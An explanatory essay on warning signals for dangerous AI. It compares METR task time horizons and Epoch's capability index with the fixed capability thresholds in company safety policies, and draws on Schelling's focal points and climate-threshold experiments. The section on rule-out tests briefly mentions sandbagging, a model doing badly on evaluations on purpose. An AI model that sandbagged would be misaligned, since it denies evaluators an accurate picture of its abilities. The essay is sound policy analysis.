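# Rates of AI progress and fixed capability thresholds as warning signals

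## Two kinds of warning signal: what a model can do, and how fast that is changing

AI companies, governments and independent testers look for two main kinds of signal that would warn them before an AI system becomes dangerous. The first is a capability threshold, a fixed level of ability that triggers a set response once a model reaches it. An example is being able to give real help to someone trying to build a biological weapon. The second is the pace of change, which researchers estimate from trends in measures such as the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.

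One series of test results can serve both purposes. In November 2025 METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI. It estimated that the model could complete, half of the time, tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a range of uncertainty from 75 to 350 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5, released three months earlier, stands at about 2 hours and 17 minutes in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page of running results. Had the new model crossed into dangerous territory? METR thought not, and judged the risk low in the scenarios that worry it most, one of which is AI systems speeding up AI research. But it also looked at how fast the series was rising. METR extended the trend six months ahead, on deliberately aggressive assumptions, and concluded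 that further development over that period would pose low risk too, if the trend held. It could not rule out a break in the trend, for instance from an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power. (Neither judgement rested on the number alone: METR also read the model's reasoning traces and relied on information from OpenAI.)

However people read the results, a warning has to come early, be right often enough that they keep believing it, and lead someone to act. Its warning time is how long before the danger arrives people recognise the signal. That recognition can come well after a model exists. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, sometimes publishes much later, and skips some prominent models.

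Earlier warnings tend to be less reliable. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind used simulated data to test a method for detecting accelerations in AI progress. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. It also had an average false positive rate of 38% on simulated histories with no acceleration. Waiting for more data would presumably reduce false alarms but leave less warning time.

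A capability threshold comes with a planned response, at least on paper, but a trend has none until someone decides what rate of progress is too fast. A rate threshold is an attempt to set that limit in advance.

### How METR builds the time horizon

The figure of 2 hours and 42 minutes is a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure because ordinary benchmarks, which are scored sets of test tasks, cover too narrow a range of difficulty. Models from five years ago score zero on a test that is hard enough for this year's models. In AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a co-author of the paper, explains that researchers had been comparing old and new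 benchmarks by rough judgement and lacked a common vertical axis.

Kwa and colleagues started by assembling 170 tasks, nearly all from software work. The shortest, such as picking which of four file names belongs to a shell script, take seconds. One task of about an hour is to infer from examples the rules for converting data files from one format to another, then write a program that does the conversion. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for simulating financial trades run thirty times faster.

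Professionals with about five years' experience on average then made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only (the *n*th root of the *n* times multiplied together), which one very slow time raises less than it would raise an ordinary average. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no human timings.

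These people started each task without prior context and with much the same instructions as the AI systems. When Kwa and colleagues timed repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A two-hour task is therefore closer to two hours of work for a new hire than for someone who knows the project.

Next, each AI model attempts each task about eight times, with software around it that lets it run commands and use tools. Every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. The last step is to fit a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task:

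$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *t* is the task's length for humans, and *h* and *β* are numbers fitted to each model's passes and failures. The logistic function, *σ*, is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half when its input is zero. The input is zero when *t* = *h*, so *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. *β* sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer.

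Under the formula, a model with a two-hour horizon and *β* = 1 has a 67% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task. Its chance reaches 80% only on tasks of half an hour or less. In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the general rule that the 80% horizon is *h* multiplied by (1/4) to the power 1/*β*. Anyone who needs an AI system to be reliable will care more about the 80% horizon, but the 50% horizon may be a better warning of danger, since an attacker can often try more than once.

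The name misleads people because the two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, not how long the AI system runs. The system usually finishes much faster. The horizon also describes an average success rate of 50% across two-hour tasks, not an even chance on each one. METR found that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks also come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons in other fields differ widely.

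METR has kept enlarging the suite, which held about 230 tasks by March 2026. It published its latest revision in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The revision added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review.

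### How Epoch AI builds the capability index

A capability index gives each model a single score, estimated statistically from its combined results on many benchmarks, and needs no human timings. The main one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Ho and colleagues describe its method.

It borrows from item response theory, a branch of the statistics of examinations. The theory places test-takers and questions on a single scale. In its simplest form, the chance that someone answers a question correctly is a logistic function of their ability minus the question's difficulty, *σ*(ability − difficulty). Where the two are equal, the chance is 50%. Ho and colleagues work with whole benchmarks in place of single questions, and with average scores in place of right and wrong answers:

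$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

*C* is the capability of model *m*, and *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*. The slope *α* is large when a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, because scores then rise sharply over a narrow range of capability.

Real scores show how this links different benchmarks. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and OTIS Mock AIME is an easier set in the style of an American school competition. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's GPT-5 mini at 19% on FrontierMath and 78% on the competition problems, and the smaller GPT-5 nano at 8% on FrontierMath. Suppose nobody had tested GPT-5 nano on the competition problems. For simplicity, set both slopes to 1 and GPT-5 mini's capability to 0. GPT-5 mini's scores then give difficulties of 1.45 for FrontierMath and −1.27 for the competition problems. GPT-5 nano's 8% on FrontierMath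 gives it a capability of −0.99, so its expected score on the competition problems is *σ*(−0.99 + 1.27), or about 57%.

This is possible because one model took both tests and both models took one of them. Without that overlap the method would be circular, since a model counts as capable if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it. In practice nobody knows any of the values at the start, so a computer searches for the set that best reproduces the scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

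Only the gaps between the numbers are meaningful, because adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. To fix the scale, the researchers gave an old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI rescales the result for its published index, on which GPT-5 mini scores about 142 and GPT-5 nano about 139.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can capture everything a model does. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than their index value predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. This limits the index's use as a warning signal, because a model could become dangerous in one field, such as virology, while its general score changed very little.

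The main difference between the two measures is that METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, while Epoch AI rates a benchmark's difficulty by how badly models do on it. *BRIDGE* (2026) combines the two approaches by deriving a difficulty scale from models' results and then calibrating it to human completion times, so that a new benchmark would not need a new round of human testing. The existing measures already agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons.

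### Exponential growth, takeoff and warning time

That logarithm needs some explaining, because almost every chart in this debate depends on it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the best time horizon today is one hour and that it doubles every six months. It will be 16 hours in two years and 256 hours in four. On an ordinary chart the early years lie flat along the bottom and the later ones climb like a wall. On a logarithmic chart, equal distances up the axis stand for equal multiplications, so that the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from 128 to 256. If *D* is the doubling time and *h*₀ the horizon at the start, then after a time *t*

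$$\log_2 h = \log_2 h_0 + \frac{t}{D}$$

which is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/*D*. A straight line on a log chart therefore means exponential growth, with a doubling time that stays the same. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time. A line that keeps bending upward means superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

But equal steps on the chart need not be equally hard for an AI system. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold jumps. A burst of quick doublings could come from the mix of tasks in the test suite, with no change in the underlying rate of progress.

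The capability index is plotted on a linear axis, where steady progress appears as a straight line. In the conversion formula that Ho and colleagues fitted, each rise of about 0.19 on their original scale corresponds to one doubling of the time horizon. A steady climb on the index and exponential growth of the horizon therefore describe the same progress in different units, and neither is evidence of a takeoff.

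Takeoff is a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast transcript, describes the mechanism. A company hands over a large share of its coding and experiments to its model, so the next and more powerful model arrives sooner. That model does even more of the work, and its successor arrives sooner still, which leaves less time at each round to check that a new model is safe. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the extreme case in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. A takeoff can begin well before that, while people still direct the research.)

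In a gradual takeoff, AI progress speeds up over years. Developers release many models in that time, so everyone can see the acceleration and there is time to debate what it means. In an abrupt takeoff, the same acceleration takes months or less, and researchers may publish only one or two measurements between the first sign of it and the danger.

Some arithmetic shows why this matters even to people who care only about fixed lines. Go back to the invented trend, and suppose that real danger begins at a horizon of 16 hours and that a company has drawn its line at 4 hours. Two doublings separate the line from the danger, which at six months each makes a year. If testing and publication use up two months, ten months of warning remain. Now let each doubling take three months. The company has not moved its line, but the warning time has dropped to four months. In general

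$$\text{warning time} = D \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{danger level}}{\text{line}}\right) - \text{delay}$$

as long as *D* stays constant. Nobody can say how much warning a capability threshold gives without some estimate of the pace.

### Four views of the evidence

Companies already use fixed thresholds. Kwa and colleagues note that many leading developers have committed to let measurements of specific capabilities determine which safeguards they put in place. Fixed thresholds are appealing because testers can determine whether a current model has crossed one without making a forecast.

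People who prefer to track trends reply that a company can't tell how long it has left from a threshold that no model has crossed. They add that the horizon of any single model is very uncertain, but much of the error is common to all models, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one point on it.

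A third group wants to act on the pace itself. Anthropic has set a rate threshold at the point where its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, according to 80,000 Hours, it plans to have stronger safeguards, with models that are harder to steal and monitoring of all its internal AI development. Other proposals would restrict the speed directly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on the leading laboratories to slow down together. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not.

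Some critics doubt the measurements. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are contrived and that the people who set the human times are a small and biased sample. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points to data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI systems manage far shorter real research tasks than the benchmark trends would suggest. If METR's horizons are too long by a constant factor, a model can appear to have crossed a threshold it has not reached, but the slope on a log chart stays the same. Naam's objection is more serious for trend tracking, because he says the gap is widening every month, and an error that grows with time distorts the slope as well.

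## The case for fixed capability thresholds

People who favour fixed thresholds want an AI company to decide how it will handle a dangerous capability before it has a model with that capability. They call such a decision an if-then commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which announced a rewritten safety policy in February 2026, gives an example from the original policy of 2023. If a model knows enough biology to help someone create dangerous weapons, then Anthropic should introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. (Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's controls.)

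Commercial pressure is the reason to set thresholds before a model exists. A company that has just paid to train a model wants to sell it, often before a rival releases something better, and its staff can usually find a reason to think a worrying test result was a fluke. Before training the model, the company has less to lose by setting a strict rule, and once it has published the rule, it can't drop it quietly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called itself a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The first version also committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI.

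Precise commitments are also easier to check. In a review of its policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished one round of model testing three days after the three-month deadline it had set itself. The lapse was trivial, but it would not have counted as a lapse if the company had only promised to test "regularly". Lawmakers can use the same format. GovAI describes company frameworks of this kind as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

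### From threat to safeguard

Each threshold starts from a threat model, which is an account of how an AI system could contribute to a disaster. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five conditions that a risk must meet before the company sets thresholds for it. There must be a plausible path from the capability to the harm, and testers must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. This last condition is a large part of the reason to set thresholds in advance, because when a harm builds slowly and people can reverse it, a company can wait to see whether it appears before responding.

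Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* works backwards from threats to thresholds. In version 3.0, from September 2025, the company identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then works out the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. It calls this set a Critical Capability Level.

The next step is a rule-out test. Testers can't measure the dangerous capability directly, because that would mean asking novices to build a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, so they choose a proxy, ideally an easier task that any model with the dangerous capability could also do. Suppose a novice could not grow a certain pathogen without help finding mistakes in a laboratory procedure. If a model can't find such mistakes, it can't give the novice that help, and the testers can rule out the dangerous capability. If it does find them,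 the testers learn much less, because the model may still fail at every other part of the job, and they need a harder test.

A model's failure on a test is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to make it succeed. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company began in October 2024 to require testing that matches the effort it would expect from an adversary. Its review that month found that some earlier tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI says it will either find a way around this or assume a conservative upper limit on what the model could have scored.

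Even if a model fails every attempt at a task during testing, it may still be able to do the task. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail 20 attempts in a row with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. An attacker who can make 50 attempts with that model has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

Models also keep improving between tests, so developers want a safety margin, with tests that trigger a warning while the model is still well short of the threshold. Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold buffer in scale. Suppose a company tests again whenever its effective compute (training computation multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency) has grown fourfold. If the danger is at least sixfold away at one test, the next test takes place with a factor of at least 1.5 to spare.

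It is hard to know that a model is still a sixfold increase in compute away from danger. Anthropic admitted in its review that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence. It dropped the number from the policy. At the time, the company thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among the limitations of its case on misaligned models the possibility that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. A margin measured in compute would give little protection against such a change.

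Somebody then has to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision and then tell the board. If the model has crossed the threshold, the company has committed to providing the corresponding safeguard. For biological and chemical misuse, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, which include AI classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers, access controls with exemptions for trusted users, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers.

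### How the companies word their thresholds

The three companies describe danger at different levels of detail. Google DeepMind's latest *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is still based on Critical Capability Levels. An outside summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, lists the kinds of misuse the framework covers as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

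| Developer | Biological or chemical threshold | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science degrees, to create or obtain and deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | None in this policy |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025), "High" level | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, relative to unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities |
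| Google DeepMind, general definition of a Critical Capability Level | The model has the minimum capabilities it would need to cause severe harm through chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | The same definition, applied to cyberattacks |

Anthropic's policy contains four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. It has none for hacking, although the company handles legal duties, such as those under SB 53, in separate documents. An outsider could not use these policies to hold all three developers to a common threshold for hacking.

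Words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" leave room for argument, but OpenAI's wording avoids one problem by fixing the baseline at 2021. If testers instead compared each new model with whatever was already available, including last year's models, the extra help might look small every time, and models could become dangerous through many small steps without any of them crossing the threshold.

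Anthropic and OpenAI both set a higher biological threshold for novel weapons. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist to design and deploy a weapon with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. There may be only hundreds of such specialists. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it could complete the whole process of making a biological threat with no human involved.

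### Smooth progress and sudden danger

None of this would be necessary if danger grew in step with ability, since developers could then watch both rise and add safeguards gradually. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses nuclear fission to explain why it might not. In a lump of uranium, each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, some of which split further atoms. What matters is the average number of successors that each neutron produces. Call it *k*. After *n* generations, a starting population of $N_0$ neutrons has become

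$$N_n = N_0\,k^n$$

After a thousand generations, a million neutrons become about 43 if *k* is 0.99 and about 21 billion if *k* is 1.01. Adding uranium a little at a time moves *k* smoothly from one value to the other without changing anything about the individual neutrons.

The supplement gives human evolution as a second example. A human brain has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's and is three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, but only humans have been to the moon. The supplement suggests that the feedback loop behind an AI takeoff could have a similar effect.

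The physics shows that a smooth cause can have an abrupt effect, but it doesn't show that AI has a critical point. The supplement claims only that AI probably has one, and acknowledges that nobody knows where it is, which makes the argument hard to use in a company policy. Reactor engineers can measure *k* and hold it very close to one, whereas AI developers have no comparable number for intelligence. The supplement concludes that people should act soon, without waiting for AI to reach some visible milestone.

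A less dramatic version of the argument needs no feedback loop. Suppose a cyberattack has 20 steps that must all succeed, and a model has the same chance of completing each one. At 80% reliability per step, the whole attack works about 1% of the time. At 90% it works 12% of the time, and at 99% it works 82% of the time. Tests of the separate steps would show only moderate improvement, so they could badly understate how close a model is to carrying out the attack. This supports thresholds that describe a complete harmful task, as OpenAI's cyber threshold does when it refers to automating operations from end to end.

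### Objections and replies

A yes-or-no threshold gives the same "no" for a model just below it as for one far below it, and doesn't show how fast a developer's models are approaching it. Developers have responded by adding more thresholds. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model that reaches its High level, and requires safeguards even during development for a model that reaches its Critical level. Google DeepMind (2025) says, in a post updated in April 2026, that it is adding Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains alongside its critical ones, and that it applies safety measures before a model reaches a critical level.

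Graded thresholds spread the work of preparing safeguards over a longer period, and the time between two crossings gives a rough idea of how fast capabilities are advancing. But that estimate is available only at the second crossing, which may be the dangerous one. The proxy tests usually produce scores, so a developer already knows more about how close a model is to a threshold than a yes-or-no result shows, and could publish that information.

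It is often unclear whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. Given suitable tools, Astra could find new vulnerabilities in many hardened systems and work out how to attack them without a human directing each step. Anthropic had faced a similar problem in February with its threshold for automated AI research. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

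Rule-out tests are likely to become less conclusive as models improve. When a weak model fails the easy proxy tasks, testers can conclude that it lacks the capability in question. A stronger model passes them, but this doesn't show whether it has the capability, and the testers may not have a harder test ready. Uncertainty is therefore greatest when a model is near the threshold, which is also when the developer most needs an answer.

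Defenders of thresholds reply that if a developer cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it should assume the model has and activate the safeguards as a precaution. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go without the safeguards, which seems right when the possible harm is a pandemic. Anthropic did something similar for AI research when it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, rather than relying only on its judgment about the threshold.

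How well this works depends on how burdensome the safeguard is. A report takes some staff time. A biology filter will turn away some legitimate researchers, though exemptions for trusted users reduce the harm. OpenAI's Critical level requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A company will be much more reluctant to do that on a mere possibility, so the commercial pressure that the threshold was meant to resist will instead influence how the company interprets "cannot rule out".

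Fixed thresholds also depend on the quality of the tests. OpenAI covers biological and chemical weapons in one category, but it prioritises biological tests and uses them as the indicator for the whole category because biological threats are potentially more severe. The tests could therefore miss a model that is unusually capable in chemistry. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical forum post, complains that the framework contains almost nothing about the tests themselves. OpenAI describes them in the reports it publishes with each model, and the post calls the tests "a mixed bag".

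Writing the tests into the policy would answer that complaint, but Anthropic tried this and gave it up. In its October 2024 changelog, the company explained that predefined tests can miss emerging risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve them in advance. It began requiring an affirmative case that a model is far enough from the threshold instead. In the current version of the policy, Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed the threshold.

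This is a serious concession, because a developer that chooses the test later regains much of the discretion that the threshold was supposed to remove. Fixing the test in advance lets outsiders check the result, but the test goes stale. Independent review could make up for some of this. Anthropic says it is working towards regular outside reviews of its risk reports, but it guarantees one only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for it, or if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and has been significantly redacted. A finding that a model falls short of the biological thresholds does not by itself trigger a review.

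Commercial pressure has also changed the commitments. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy separated what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now commits to delaying development only when a highly capable model is involved and it has either clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that all competitors that have or will soon have one have strong safety measures that Anthropic doesn't yet match. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, though it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". In August 2026, Free Press Journal's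 *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it.

A company may revise a threshold because it has learned something or because the threshold has become inconvenient, and outsiders can't always tell which. When Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, it said the new version better tracked the threat. Anyone can compare the two texts and judge, because Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of many of its revisions. This openness is an advantage over a private judgement made after the test results are in, but it is much weaker than a binding promise.

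Shared rules would deal with the competitive problem more directly. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* describes an essay, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, which proposes that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. Common standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word or word fragment as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower is better.

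Perplexity is a continuous number, so it would show how close a model is to the threshold as well as whether it has crossed it. Companies would have to agree on which text to use and how to measure perplexity, since both affect the result. Like a capability index, perplexity could also miss a model that is dangerous in only one field.

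## Why an arbitrary red line can still work politically

A red line is a capability or behaviour that someone, usually a group of states, publicly declares off limits for AI. Developers and governments that want a shared line must agree where to put it, but nobody knows at what level of ability the danger begins. Any exact position is therefore partly arbitrary, and anyone who dislikes the line can ask why it isn't a little higher. Supporters can answer with an old argument from bargaining theory that a line can hold even if nobody can justify its exact position, as long as each party expects the others to treat it as the limit.

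### Focal points and poison gas

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) developed this idea in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. In his best-known example, two people must meet in New York on a certain day but can't contact each other to agree on a time or place. Each has to guess where the other will go, knowing that the other is guessing too. Many of the people Schelling asked chose Grand Central Station at noon. The station has no special merit as a meeting place, except that the other person is likely to think of it. Schelling called such an option a focal point.

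*Focal points in experimental bargaining games* sets out Schelling's argument that focal points matter even between parties who can talk to each other, as governments can. The argument works backwards from a deadline. Just before the deadline there is no time for another offer, so each side has to guess what the other will accept, much like the two people in New York. If both know which agreement they would reach then, they can expect to reach it earlier as well. Schelling also describes a retreating army that makes its stand at a river. The enemy can believe that the army will go no further, because there is no equally obvious place to stop beyond the river.

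Other considerations can outweigh a focal point. In *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2014) had players bargain against a deadline over valuable objects whose positions didn't affect their value. In some games the positions suggested an unequal or wasteful division. The players strongly tended to agree on efficient divisions. A conspicuous line probably helps most when the parties care more about having a limit than about where it is.

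In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling used the same reasoning to explain why the European armies of the Second World War did not use gas against each other. Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* reproduces the passage. These countries had signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed chemical weapons, but Schelling didn't think the treaty alone explained their restraint. In his view, it gave both sides an agreement they could keep if they chose, and only the threat of retaliation with gas enforced it.

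The two sides could have permitted gas only against soldiers, only in defence, only in shells or only after a warning, and Schelling accepts that some of these limits might have made sense. But "some gas", unlike "no gas", raises questions of how much, where and in what circumstances, and enemies in the middle of a war have no good way to settle them.

The general argument is that each side will hold back only if it expects the other to do the same, and both must have the same limit in mind. A conspicuous line gives them a shared limit without further negotiation. The line must also be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Then even a small violation matters, because the other side will take it as a sign that the limit no longer applies. The line's exact position matters less than this shared understanding, but it still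 matters, because a line far beyond the point of danger would not protect anyone.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested whether people cooperate to avoid a catastrophe that strikes at a threshold. They varied whether the players knew where the threshold was and, separately, whether the players knew how bad the catastrophe would be. Barrett and Dannenberg found that collective action to avoid the catastrophe was "virtually assured" when the players knew the threshold, even if they were unsure how much damage they would suffer. Cooperation collapsed when the location of the threshold was uncertain.

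Suppose ten countries will each lose $30 billion in a catastrophe unless they cut their combined emissions by 100 units, and each unit costs the country that cuts it $1 billion. If the other nine have cut 10 units each, the tenth can spend $10 billion to avoid losing $30 billion, so it does. If nobody else has cut anything, it would have to spend $100 billion to avoid the same loss, so it doesn't. Each country wants to do its share if it expects the others to do theirs. Economists call this a coordination game, and Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that in this situation "nature herself enforces an agreement".

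Now suppose the countries know only that the required cut is between 50 and 150 units, with every value equally likely. Cutting 150 units would guarantee safety, at a cost of $15 billion per country. But within that range, each additional unit lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which is worth $0.3 billion to the country that spends $1 billion to cut it. Every country does better by cutting nothing, whatever the others do, so each loses $30 billion. This is a prisoners' dilemma, since all of them would have been better off cooperating.

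How wide can the uncertainty be before cooperation fails? If *X* is a country's loss in the catastrophe, *c* the cost of a unit and *w* the width of the range, an extra unit within the range is worth its cost to a single country only if

$$\frac{X}{w} > c, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad w < \frac{X}{c}$$

In the example, the range has to be narrower than 30 units. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted such a dividing line, with success where uncertainty is small and failure where it is large. Players' behaviour in the laboratory strongly supported the prediction.

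AI looks much more like the uncertain case, which makes it less likely that fear alone will bring states together. Experts disagree about where the danger begins, and some doubt that there is a sharp threshold at all. The formula also suggests that a government that takes human extinction seriously (a very large *X*) might hold back where one that expects only a few more cyberattacks would not. Governments have to argue about these stakes, whereas laboratory players can learn them from the experimenter. The temptation to defect is also greater with AI, because a developer that carries on after its rivals stop may take the whole market, while a country that fails to cut its emissions mostly just saves money.

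A red line doesn't remove this uncertainty, since declaring it at 100 units doesn't move the point at which the catastrophe occurs. But the ten countries can penalize crossing the line, whether or not crossing it sets off the catastrophe. In the gas case, an army that used a small amount of gas had far more to fear from the enemy's reply than from the gas itself. The experiments therefore support Schelling's argument only for lines that come with a predictable response, and an AI red line with no agreed response leaves the prisoners' dilemma unchanged.

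Better measurement could also help by narrowing the range. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes initial experimental evidence that warnings of an approaching threshold may make cooperation more likely. Supporters of fixed lines therefore have a reason to want someone to track trends too.

### The 2°C target

Climate policy has long had a famous and arguably arbitrary line, 2°C of warming. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 recognised "the scientific view" that warming should stay below it (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2013). But in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target*, Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues (2016) write that the public thinks scientists identified 2°C as a safe limit, when no scientific assessment had clearly justified or defended it as one. They call the target a political consensus, based on what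 policymakers at the time considered both achievable and tolerable.

In a 2014 commentary in *Nature*, the political scientist David Victor and the former NASA official Charles Kennel called the 2°C warming goal "wrong-headed" and "effectively unachievable", according to Eco-Business' *Ditch UN temperature target for global warming, study says*. Their more interesting complaint is that a temperature goal doesn't specify what any particular country should do. Diplomats who agree to one can't tell what they have committed their countries to, Kennel says in a university press release, *Ditch the 2C warming goal* (2014). They also argued that the goal let politicians "pretend that they are organising for action", a line quoted by edie. They wanted to replace it with "vital signs" of the planet's health.

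Others defended the target on its merits. Climate Analytics' *Rebuttal of "Ditch the 2°C warming goal!"* rejects the claims that the limit was out of reach and that nobody could translate it into national emission limits. Schellnhuber, Rahmstorf and Winkelmann (2016), in *Why the right climate target was agreed in Paris*, argue that the range of 1.5–2°C reflects the latest scientific understanding of the risks. A blog post, *Ditch the 2°C limit*, makes a point closer to Schelling's. It argues that governments had fought hard to agree on this number, and that asking them to reopen it in favour of an array of indicators would be "an invitation to inaction". Even if another measure were scientifically better, countries would need years to agree on it.

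Both sides seem to me to be partly right, but about different things.

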